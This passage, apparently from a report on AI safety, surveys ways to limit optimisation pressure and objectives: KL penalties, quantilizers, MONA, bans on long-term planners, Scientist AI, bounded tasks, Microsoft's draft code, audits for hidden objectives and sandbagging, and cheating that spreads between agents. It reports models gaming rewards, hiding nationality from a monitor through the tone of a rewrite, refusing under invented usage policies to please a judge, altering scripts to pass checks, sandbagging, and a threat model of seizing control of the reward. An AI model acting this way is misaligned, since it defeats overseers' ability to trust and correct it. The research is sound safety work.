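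Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, generalises the rising part of the curve. For any limit on the number of bits, however small, there is some proxy within that limit and some positive λ for which the agent does better than V₀. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise the agent would gain nothing by choosing among them.

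The proof uses a proxy equal to a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. The noise favours no policy on average, so a little optimisation does more good than harm. The initial rate of improvement is proportional to how much the base policies vary in true value.

The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but a designer's actual proxy may not be one. Errors in real proxies are often systematic, and an outage count will always favour loosened thresholds. In the example, if 100 of the plans loosened the thresholds, 100 made real improvements and 800 did nothing, the true reward would start falling as soon as λ rose above zero. The theorem also doesn't specify which λ to use or how large the gain will be.

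*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the same point about distance from the base policy. A large change to the policy may lead to behaviour that the scorer judges accurately, while a small one can concentrate the policy on a nearby exploit. The paper cites research that found four patterns under different conditions as optimisation pressure rises: steady improvement, improvement then decline, immediate decline, and decline then improvement.

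Developers use the same KL penalty when they train language models on human preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind its reward model was trained on, where the scores are more likely to be right. If training makes an answer 100 times more likely, the model incurs a penalty of ln(100), or about 4.6, each time it gives that answer. Another method is early stopping, which means ending training before the model has learned much about what scores well. Both methods work by limiting what the agent can learn to do, which also limits how useful it can become.

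### Quantilizers

A high enough proxy score can outweigh the KL penalty for any departure from the base policy. An agent with λ = 2 chooses the dangerous maintenance plan 3% of the time when the plan scores 2 on the proxy, but would choose it almost every time if the plan scored 10.

A quantilizer limits how much a high score can raise an action's probability. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the designer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, perhaps weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

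The safety guarantee follows in a few lines. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, which is never negative and which nobody has to know. The trusted distribution's expected cost is

C = Σ γ(a) c(a)

The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and divides the probabilities of what remains by q so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

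P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ C/q

With q = 0.1, the grid agent would choose among the top 100 maintenance plans, of which 99 are good and one is dangerous. It would pick the dangerous plan 1% of the time and earn an average true reward of 0.98, which is better than the KL penalty achieves at any λ. With q = 0.001, it would pick the dangerous plan every time. The choice of q therefore matters a lot, though the example favours the quantilizer because so many good plans are tied just below the dangerous one.

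Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee can achieve a higher expected utility. A method that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution would break the guarantee if all the hidden harm came from that action. Within that limit, an agent maximises expected utility by giving each action as much probability as allowed, starting with the highest-ranked, until the total reaches one. A quantilizer does exactly this.

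The guarantee limits the risk of each use, so the total risk grows with repeated use. Suppose an action from the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1, then C is one in a million, and with q = 0.01 the expected cost per use is at most one in ten thousand. Over 10,000 uses, the expected number of catastrophes could be as high as 1, so the guarantee no longer offers any protection. If every use independently carried the maximum risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%, compared with 1% for 10,000 actions from the trusted distribution. A safety case for a quantilizer therefore needs a cap on the number of uses as well as a value for q.

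The guarantee weakens faster on long tasks. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions in a row and each time picks from the better half of its options. No single choice becomes more than twice as likely as before, but a particular sequence of 20 choices can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. If the harm lies in the sequence, as it does in a data leak, the limit on each decision provides very little assurance. The agent could avoid this by applying the rule once to complete plans, but it would then have to rank them in advance. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which ordinary quantilizers do badly.

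Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, examines when imitating the trusted distribution is better than quantilizing. Suppose the distribution's actions score 50 on average but do hidden harm averaging 1 point. Imitation then guarantees an average true value of 49. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses from the top tenth of those actions, where the hidden harm could average 10, so its choices must score more than 59 on average to guarantee a better result. If the top tenth of human plans score only slightly above average, imitation has the better guarantee.

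Carey's analysis also depends on the hidden effects being harmful. If ordinary actions can have large unseen benefits as well as harms, a quantilizer might keep or multiply the harms and lose the benefits that used to offset them. Carey finds that only pure imitation offers any guarantee in that case.

Training a quantilizer for a complex agent is also an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Best-of-n sampling approximates a quantilizer without special training. It generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so no answer can become more than n times as likely as it would be in a single sample. With n = 100, it has the same limit on expected cost as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Wahi also gives a limit on its KL divergence, ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for 100 samples. This method is practical for text that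 a system can generate and discard. But a retailer that wants the best-selling of 100 campaigns has to run all 100 to identify it, unless it trusts a prediction of their sales.

### A base policy that isn't safe

Both the KL penalty and the quantilizer keep an agent close to a starting point, so they are only as safe as that starting point. Suppose 1% of the emails human marketers write are misleading, and these sell best. A quantilizer that imitates the marketers with q = 0.01 will send only misleading emails. This reaches the formula's limit of 0.01/0.01 = 1.

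The KL penalty has a related problem, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains. If the base model sometimes produces bad outputs, so does the best policy under the penalty. Making those outputs rarer then lowers the total score, which includes the penalty. The developer can use the penalty to keep a model from acquiring new faults, but it also makes existing faults harder to remove.

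Theorem 3 doesn't resolve this, because its base policy is uninformed. The robot on the floor is safe because it lacks the skills to do anything. Developers start from a language model trained on human writing because it has learned a great deal about people and computers, and the theorem doesn't show that such a model is harmless.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explicitly assumes that someone can supply an initial policy that is already safe. It proves a guarantee for a method that can limit how much more likely each action becomes relative to that policy, much as a quantilizer does. The proof is by induction, with the safe initial policy as the base case. If the risk was acceptable at one step of policy improvement, it remains so at the next.

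For the grid, the current human-run system is a reasonable candidate because it has a long safety record. The retailer is in a weaker position because, although its past emails show what its staff tended to write, few shops would have checked how many customers those emails misled.

### Objectives that change and models that don't

Theorems 1 and 2 assume that the designer fixes the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that updating the proxy could help. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn about the designer's wishes directly from the environment.

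Experiments with language models support this up to a point. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examined repeated rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a stronger reward model in place of people. The gap between the proxy and the stronger model narrowed from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the base policy in each round was the most robust approach, but it also left the model less room to improve.

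*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. A model trained against a fixed reward model can exploit a quirk like this indefinitely. The paper proposes giving the reward model information about the internal state of the model being trained, so that the scoring adapts as that model changes.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated the designer's work of patching the objective. Their method, Dynalize, uses a language model to periodically read outputs from training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every output. They tested it on clinical counselling and creative writing. Training on the reward model alone kept raising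 the reward score but eventually worsened performance on outside benchmarks. With the evolving penalties, training could run longer and performance improved.

Without penalties, the bad habits spread to most responses and even appeared in the model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score. This is a good argument for updating an objective when failures show up early and are easy to observe. The argument is weaker for the power grid, where the first clear sign of a missing penalty might be a blackout.

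By contrast, most deployed models are frozen, meaning their training has stopped. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model isn't explicitly maximising an outcome-based objective, though it may act as if it were, and they leave open when frozen systems are safe. The CoinRun agent was also frozen, and it pursued the end of the level rather than the coin it had been rewarded for reaching. A retailer can't use Theorem 1 to predict what such an agent will do, because the theorem assumes the agent maximises the proxy.

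When the model is frozen, a system can still be optimised against a score by selecting among the model's outputs or rewriting its prompt. Wahi compares these two methods with changing the model's weights. In one production system Wahi describes, a prompt change raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the automated judge scored more highly, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

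A developer can read a prompt, compare versions and undo a bad revision, none of which is easy with weights. But a short edit can change behaviour a lot, so limiting the number of edits doesn't limit how far the agent departs from its base policy. The retailer's agent applies similar optimisation pressure when it tests headlines and keeps the ones that perform best, even if nobody retrains the model.

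### Tests of weaker optimisation

The KL penalty has a mixed record in recent experiments on language models. Liu and colleagues used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the true reward and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then trained other models to score well with these smaller judges. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, their scores rose while the large model's scores fell. Liu and colleagues left out the KL penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance. A heavy enough penalty would still have prevented the reward hacking, by holding the models at their starting point.

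Judges that reasoned before scoring appeared to solve the problem, since models trained on them also scored very well with gpt-oss-120b. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the Llama model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request broke, and add an assessment declaring its refusal appropriate. This strategy achieved a win rate of about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

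The stand-in for the true reward was itself a proxy, and the Llama model had learned to exploit it too. This matters for other studies because many also use a strong model to check for reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), for example, reports that most existing methods over-optimised the proxy, while a method that restricted the model to behaviour covered by its reward model's training data earned the highest true score. But that true score came from a model based on Llama3-8B, which is much smaller than the model that was fooled by invented usage policies.

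Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalise steep gradients during training instead of limiting how far the model moves. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they argue that exploits are often narrow peaks in the proxy reward. For example, a particular format might fool a judge into accepting a wrong answer, while similar answers in other formats fail. The penalty steers the model towards flatter regions, where the proxy is more likely to be accurate.

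This worked better than a KL penalty across their experiments, including a test in which a 0.5-billion-parameter model solved school maths problems for a judge three times its size. Their theory covers only exploits that form narrow peaks, but a proxy can also be wrong over a broad, flat region. An outage count that rewards any loosening of the thresholds might be an example.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the direction of each update to the model's weights. They found that the direction changed much more in training runs that led to reward hacking than in clean ones. Confining updates to directions taken from clean training delayed the use of shortcuts in mathematical reasoning and preserved more of the model's performance. As with a safe base policy, this method requires a trustworthy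 reference to start from.

Developers also have reasons to drop these limits. Ackermann and colleagues report that the KL penalty slows training and may not improve performance, and that the teams behind recent models such as GLM-4.5 and Olmo have stopped using it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Baldo and colleagues describe a wider shift from learned preference scores to rewards that a program can check, because these allow much longer optimisation. A correct answer to a maths problem is harder to fake than a pleasing one, but checks on an agent's work are often easier to get around. In the KPI scenarios, some agents passed the checks by changing the data or scripts they relied on.

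## Restricting the kind of objective an agent may have

Limits on optimisation pressure make an agent pursue its objective less hard without changing the kind of objective it has. Other proposals rule out whole kinds of objective, most often those that depend on results far in the future. A proposal may restrict the instruction, the training reward or the learned goal, and that choice affects what it would prevent and how anyone could enforce it.

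### A ban on capable long-term planners

The most sweeping proposal comes from Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their *Science* paper, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argues that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

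Cohen and colleagues start with an agent that plans far ahead to maximise a reward that people control. If people might at some point withhold the reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove their control over it, provided it gets the opportunity. They extend this argument from agents trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to long-term planners in general, since people can also get in the way of other long-term goals.

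A simple example shows why the horizon matters. Suppose an agent earns one point a day and its operators will stop the points after ten days. If it complies, it gets 10 points. It could instead try to seize control of the scoring. If that works, it gets a point every day until its horizon ends, and if it fails, it gets nothing. With a chance of success s and a horizon of T days, the attempt earns s × T points on average, so the agent does better by trying when s is greater than 10/T.

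| Horizon | Chance of success above which seizing control pays |
|---|---|
| 10 days | never pays |
| 30 days | 33% |
| 1 year | 2.7% |
| 10 years | 0.27% |
| 100 years | 0.03% |

Both conditions in the proposed ban affect this calculation. A longer horizon lowers the chance of success the agent needs, and greater capability raises its actual chance. The example leaves out Carlsmith's other conditions, such as a reluctance to break rules or a penalty for failure that is worse than losing the points. It also assumes the agent cares about the reward it was trained on, which the CoinRun agent did not.

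The other half of the argument is that testing won't identify the dangerous agents. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, argues that a tester can learn whether a system would try to escape human control only by giving it a chance to do so. If the chance is real, the test could go catastrophically wrong. If it is fake, a sufficiently capable agent may notice and behave well until it gets a real one.

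Testing still reveals a good deal about today's agents, which broke rules in the KPI scenarios and formed cartels in simulated businesses. But Claude Fable 5 had already reasoned that it could skip a payment because its customers were simulated. If a more capable agent made that kind of distinction, testing it would be worthless. Cohen and colleagues' claim is about agents that plan far more effectively than people do, so good results from testing weaker agents can't refute it.

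### What the ban would cover

The hardest objection concerns what counts as a long-term objective. Suppose a developer trains a model with rewards for tasks that take a few hours, and a retailer then tells an agent built on it to develop a loyal customer base over five years. If the ban applies to the training reward, this agent is legal, even if it is excellent at planning over five years. If the ban applies to instructions, the retailer breaks the law by giving that instruction. If it applies to the model's capabilities, it might cover any general-purpose model that is good enough at planning.

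Many systems with long planning horizons are also harmless. Software that schedules transformer replacements on an electricity grid may plan over decades, but it can only print a schedule. A definition of "sufficiently capable" has to exclude that software while including an agent that could resist its operators, and someone has to draw that line before the dangerous system exists. Controlling resources is a cruder test, but a regulator can apply it by measuring computing power. The threshold would need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power.

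A country that banned long-term planners would also lose some of the benefits of AI. Much of the work people most want to hand over, such as developing a drug or maintaining a power grid, takes years and depends on results at the end. Developers elsewhere might build long-term planners anyway. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is. It would do little to stop a marketing agent from sending misleading emails, because those can increase sales within a week.

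A firm might also get around a ban by chaining short tasks together. One agent could plan this week's campaign and leave notes for the agent that plans the next, so that together they follow a strategy lasting years. Whether this recreates the original danger depends on why each agent follows the notes. If each agent is scored only on its own week, it has no reason to sacrifice that week's result for a later gain. But if the firm selects agents whose successors do well, it again rewards planning for the long term.

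### Rewarding a step before its results are known

Training an agent on a short horizon doesn't have to make it short-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, presents a Google DeepMind method that removes foresight from the optimisation and has an overseer supply it instead.

Ordinary RL trains an agent to choose the action at step i that maximises

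rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ sets how much later rewards count. If an early action makes a later reward easier to get, training reinforces the early action, whether or not anyone understands why it helped. MONA instead maximises

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ

at each step and ignores everything afterwards. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer may be a person, a trained model or a whole research project, but must give the score without seeing what the action led to.

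MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undesired high score. The data leak assembled from permitted actions has the same structure, but MONA changes the agent's incentive to assemble the parts and doesn't need a monitor that recognises the result. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simplified causal model, that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present situation, immediate reward and present approval, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary RL agent has an incentive to control all of them.

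### The loan experiment

In one test, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text alone. A second model penalised any reference to nationality in the rewrite.

The researchers built the data so that following the rule would make an agent less accurate. The sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality always matched it. An agent that obeyed the rule could therefore decide correctly no more than about 70% of the time.

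The agent trained with ordinary RL beat that ceiling, although the monitor rarely penalised it. It had learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its rewrite. One Welsh applicant, whom the data marked for acceptance, earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent wrote that these figures resulted in "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", a nationality the data marked for rejection, the agent wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". Swapping nationalities across the test set sharply reduced the agent's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on nationality.

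The MONA agent received the same rewards for the same steps. But its training never passed the reward for the final decision back to the rewrite, so it had nothing to gain from a coded summary. Changing the nationality did not affect its decisions, and its score was roughly the best an agent could achieve without that information. Its accuracy was about 30 percentage points below perfect, and closing that gap would have required information it had been told not to use.

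In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid them. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding outcomes can produce a code between two steps, but weak evidence that a monitor's penalties drive an agent to use one.

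In a second test, the agent wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A model scored each test for correctness but not for how much of the problem it covered, and this score counted only a tenth as much as the later score for passing the tests. An agent trained with ordinary RL learned to write correct but trivial tests and earned a high measured reward. An agent trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests, so its apparent loss in performance came only from the flawed reward.

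Both of these tasks had just two steps, and the researchers had told the programming model to write incorrect solutions at first so that training had something to improve. They also tried auctions in which two agents could profit by agreeing whose turn it was to win. They expected ordinary RL to produce lasting collusion and MONA to prevent it. But the ordinary agents only experimented with coordination before going back to competing, so MONA's effect on collusion is untested.

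### What an overseer cannot foresee

The performance MONA lost in the loan experiment was unwanted, but in other tasks it would lose useful performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored moves on how promising they looked would have discouraged it.

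The MONA paper proves two results that bound how much performance is lost under MONA. If the approval score equals the future reward an expert would earn, an agent trained with MONA does at least as well as the expert on the measured reward. If the score equals the future reward under the best possible play, the agent matches the best possible play. An actual overseer judges future reward less accurately than the second case assumes, and the agent can't be trained to use long-term strategies whose value the overseer doesn't see.

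For the shoe retailer, that would rule out much of what makes the agent useful. Headline testing works because nobody can predict which headline will sell. Under MONA, a marketing manager would score each campaign plan on whether it looked sound, and next month's sales figures could not affect the score. The agent would lose the incentive to build up a false sense of scarcity over a series of emails, but it would also be unable to discover an honest sequence that no manager would have thought of.

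Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA does not prevent undesired actions that earn reward within a single step. It would not stop an agent from sending one misleading email that immediately produces sales. In the programming test, an agent could still write code that recognised the test inputs and printed the expected answers. The designer has to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, but a very capable agent might do serious harm in a very small step.

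The method also fails if the approval score depends on results. In another version of the loan test, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and used its success to score the rewrite. The agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen model through the summary's tone, and the original problem returned. A real overseer could make the same mistake less obviously. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden signal, expect the application to score well and bid up the price. The overseer would then approve the signal without knowing it existed.

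In intermediate settings, training looks ahead a fixed number of steps before the overseer's estimate takes over. Longer horizons generally made cheating more likely in a simple grid world, but an agent with unreliable approval needed a somewhat longer one to do the task well. The relationship isn't strict. Farquhar and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A law setting a maximum horizon therefore couldn't assume that every shorter horizon is safer, though the general tendency supports some limit.

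Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They advised better monitoring first. They also cite the researcher Richard Ngo's objection that a model trained with a short horizon might still learn to pursue goals of its own. MONA removes one reason for a model to learn long-term schemes, but not the tendencies it has already picked up from human writing.

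### A system without goals

Bengio has since proposed building a non-agentic system instead of an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with Cohen and others, describes the design, called Scientist AI. It is meant to explain observations rather than to act on the world or please people. One component generates theories that could account for the data, and another uses them to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty, so when several theories fit the evidence, the answer reflects all of them rather than only the one that looks best.

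If asked whether an email campaign will mislead customers, such a system would give a probability. In principle, no reward depends on what happens next, including whether the campaign goes ahead or someone switches the system off, so the system would lack the incentive in Cohen and colleagues' argument.

People could still use the answers to build an agent. A retailer could ask which of a thousand emails would sell best, send that one, report the sales and ask again. This loop would have the same goal as the original marketing agent, even though the system itself has none. Scientist AI may remove the danger that the model works against its user, but the user's own objective could still be harmful or merely too crude.

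The proposal also includes using the system as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action leads to harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was too high. This is again an action-level control, though it would predict consequences better than today's classifiers. As with a quantilizer, a small risk allowed at each use would add up over many uses. An operator could avoid some of this accumulated risk by having the system assess the whole campaign in advance, if the agent had already settled on its plan.

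Scientist AI began as a research plan. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. The main technical question is whether its answers can be reliable enough where they matter most, such as in predicting the effects of an action nobody has taken before. It is also unclear whether companies would pay for it, since they are paying for agents that complete work, and a system that only gives probabilities would leave that work to someone else.

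### Tasks that end

A less radical restriction would give agents only bounded tasks, with a fixed amount to achieve and a point at which to stop. For example, an agent could be told to write product pages for 40 shoes by Friday, rather than to raise sales. Bostrom's idea of domesticity, a goal of modest scope, is an early version. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes a similar preference for systems that concentrate on particular problems, and contrasts them with "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

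A bounded task limits what an agent can gain. In the example of the ten-day reward, an agent that could never earn more than 10 points would have nothing to gain by seizing control, however long it expected to exist. But the limit works only if the agent stops when it is fairly sure it has finished. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it keeps counting and checking.

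Suppose an agent gets 1 point for a finished task and is 99% sure that it has finished. Each further check halves the remaining doubt, so the first raises its expected score by 0.005 points, the second by 0.0025, the third by 0.00125 and the fourth by 0.000625. If there is no penalty for checking, the agent never has a reason to stop, and it may also have reason to prevent anyone from interfering with its work. If it loses 0.001 points for each check, it makes three and stops. A bounded task therefore needs a finite goal and either a penalty for effort or an instruction to accept a stated level of confidence.

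Even when a designer intends a task to have a clear end, an agent can learn to delay that end if its actions affect when the task stops. In Farquhar and colleagues' grid world, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. The task ends when a camera sees a block go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to push one block in front of the camera and then put both blocks in the hole. This raised its total score as long as the detour took fewer than 100 extra steps. The MONA agent pushed in one block and finished.

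Repetition can also turn bounded tasks into an unbounded one. A retailer who orders a new one-week campaign every Monday has a permanent campaign, and each one leaves customers a little more used to false urgency. A deployment limit would control how long the agent runs but not the scope of its objective, because an agent can pursue a ten-year goal for five minutes.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has proposed a rule for agents with any kind of task. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the code's single overriding objective is for people to keep meaningful control over AI. The trade publication THE Journal reported that this objective ranks above finishing a task, and that a model must fail rather than work around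 the rules.

According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), the code requires models to work within the bounds their operators request and forbids them from expanding their goals on their own. Any sub-agents they use must operate under limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions. Models may not resist correction and must keep their reasoning visible.

The rule against expanding goals addresses a failure that has already happened. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, on an attack in July in which roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR concluded that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how an evaluation was being scored. Nobody had asked them to investigate the scoring, but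 they adopted this as a goal because it would help them achieve the one they already had.

But the code does little about a goal that is too broad from the start. If an operator tells an agent to "raise sales," the agent can pursue that goal relentlessly without expanding it. The code's rules against deception would apply to false claims, but not to thousands of truthful emails about low stock. Cohen and colleagues would forbid some objectives even when a user sincerely wants them, whereas Microsoft's draft mostly lets the user choose the objective and restricts how the model may pursue it.

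Reuters also reports that models would have to treat any conduct violation as a failure. The effect of this rule depends on how training scores an honest failure. For example, the clinical-trial agent could not meet its quota honestly. If honest failure and a detected violation both score 0, and an undetected violation scores 1, cheating can't lower the agent's score, and it raises the average score unless detection is certain. If a detected violation scores −9 instead, cheating lowers the agent's average score once the chance of detection exceeds 10%. A code that ranks control above task completion needs this second kind of scoring, in which a violation is worse than giving up.

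Microsoft hasn't used the code in training yet, so there is no evidence on whether it works. The company opened a six-week public consultation and planned to publish a revised version by the end of 2026 to guide its model development from 2027.

### Checking what a model is trying to do

These proposals differ a great deal in what an inspector would have to examine.

| Restriction | What an inspector can examine | What could still go wrong |
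|---|---|---|
| Ban on long-term planners | Computing power, training tasks and their length | A model trained on short tasks plans further ahead than expected |
| MONA | Whether later results affect the reward for a step | The model keeps tendencies from before this training |
| Scientist AI | The training method and how users apply the answers | Users put the system in a loop that pursues a goal |
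| Bounded tasks | The written instruction and the stopping rule | The agent interferes with the signal that ends the task |
| Microsoft's draft code | The code and the training based on it | The trained model doesn't follow the code |

Reading an instruction takes seconds, but a regulator would need access to millions of them. Inspecting a training reward is harder, but possible with the developer's cooperation. With MONA, for example, the inspector would check whether any information about later results reaches the approval score. A reward model is harder to understand than a formula, so the inspector might have to test it on many examples to find out what it scores highly.

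A model's learned goal is difficult to restrict because, as developers acknowledge, it may not match the one they documented. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values the company intends its models to have and warns that their behaviour might not always reflect them. A regulator who approved the constitution would be approving Anthropic's intentions, and would still need a way to identify the model's learned goal before approving the model.

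Anthropic tested whether auditors could uncover a model's hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high ratings from the reward models used in training, even where those ratings were faulty. They gave it documents describing 52 invented faults, such as rating recipes higher if they include chocolate, then trained it to exploit most of these faults and to avoid revealing that it was doing so. The model also exploited some faults that appeared only in the documents, which suggested it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits.

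Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it within the three days allowed. Those three searched the training data, tried to provoke the model into revealing its objective, and used sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed. An outside regulator without access to the weights and training data would be in the same position.

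The result is encouraging but covers one model with one artificial objective. The training data contained documents about the faults that the model exploited, so a team could find evidence by searching the data well. An auditor of the CoinRun agent would have had no such documents and would have had to notice what was missing from the training levels. The teams in Anthropic's exercise also had reason to suspect a problem, whereas an auditor of a commercial model may be looking for a goal that doesn't exist and has to decide when to stop.

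Auditors were less successful in a later exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain evaluations, and the auditing team could not reliably tell which. Tests that relied on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Training the models on a single correct example restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

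Those models concealed only an ability, but a ban limited to "sufficiently capable" agents depends on measuring both ability and objective. The training method recovered the concealed ability even when the auditors couldn't tell which models had concealed it, so it would still help a regulator who only needed to know how capable a model was. No comparable method is known to reveal a model's hidden objective. Cohen and colleagues' controls on resources avoid that difficulty because an inspector can measure a developer's computing power without knowing the resulting model's objective.

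## Limiting amplification

A cap on copies or emails, like a limit on computing power, works without anyone knowing a model's objective. It limits how much damage a flaw can do, including one nobody has found yet, but it doesn't make an agent behave better.

### What each multiplier does to a small bias

Suppose the shoe retailer's marketing agent exaggerates a stock shortage in one of every hundred emails. If it sends 1,000 emails a week, ten of them mislead someone, and the shop could correct that with a few apologies.

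Running more copies of an agent increases the total number of errors, even though each copy's error rate stays the same. If 5,000 shops run the agent, they send 50,000 misleading emails a week, and because the copies share a flaw, their errors skew in the same direction instead of cancelling out. Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

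A faster agent can do more before anyone notices, and it goes through more rounds of selection, each of which can make a bias worse. Suppose misleading headlines sell slightly better, so that each round of headline testing multiplies the odds of a misleading email by 1.05. If 1% of emails are misleading at first, half will be after about 94 rounds. That would take almost eight years for a marketing team that tests once a month, but only about three months for an agent that tests every day.

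Resources such as money and computing power let an agent do more of whatever it already does. They can also shift the balance between honest and misleading work. For example, an agent might put 1% of its budget into misleading campaigns that return 10% a month and the rest into honest ones that return 5%. If it reinvests the returns from each kind in the same kind, misleading campaigns will make up 14% of the budget after five years. Reid and colleagues describe a similar loop in which more capable agents win better deals and use the money to buy computing power that makes them more capable still. Experiments support the claim that more capable agents win better deals, but the rest of the loop is extrapolation.

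A larger audience increases the effect of an action without increasing the number of actions. An agent may take a single action to place an advert that a platform shows to two million people, so a limit on audience has to count recipients.

Imitation can pass the bias to agents that never had it. Suppose each misleading email prompts other agents to send R more on average. With R = 0.5, one email leads to a total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2 emails. With R = 0.9 the total is 10, and with R = 1 or more the total keeps growing until no agents are left to copy the email. Small reductions in copying therefore matter most when R is just below 1, and lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8, for example, halves the total.

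The multipliers also compound. Ten times as many copies, each working ten times as fast for ten times the audience, have a thousand times the effect. Capping one multiplier achieves little if operators can increase another.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Imitation has been the easiest multiplier to study in the laboratory. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents were forbidden to get around the tests and told to report a task they couldn't complete. Cheating meant writing code that returned whatever answer the faulty test expected. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted it.

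Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat then cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Both team figures come from one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The gap may also exaggerate the influence of teammates, because some problems are probably more tempting to cheat on, and an agent whose teammate had cheated was more likely to be working on one of those.

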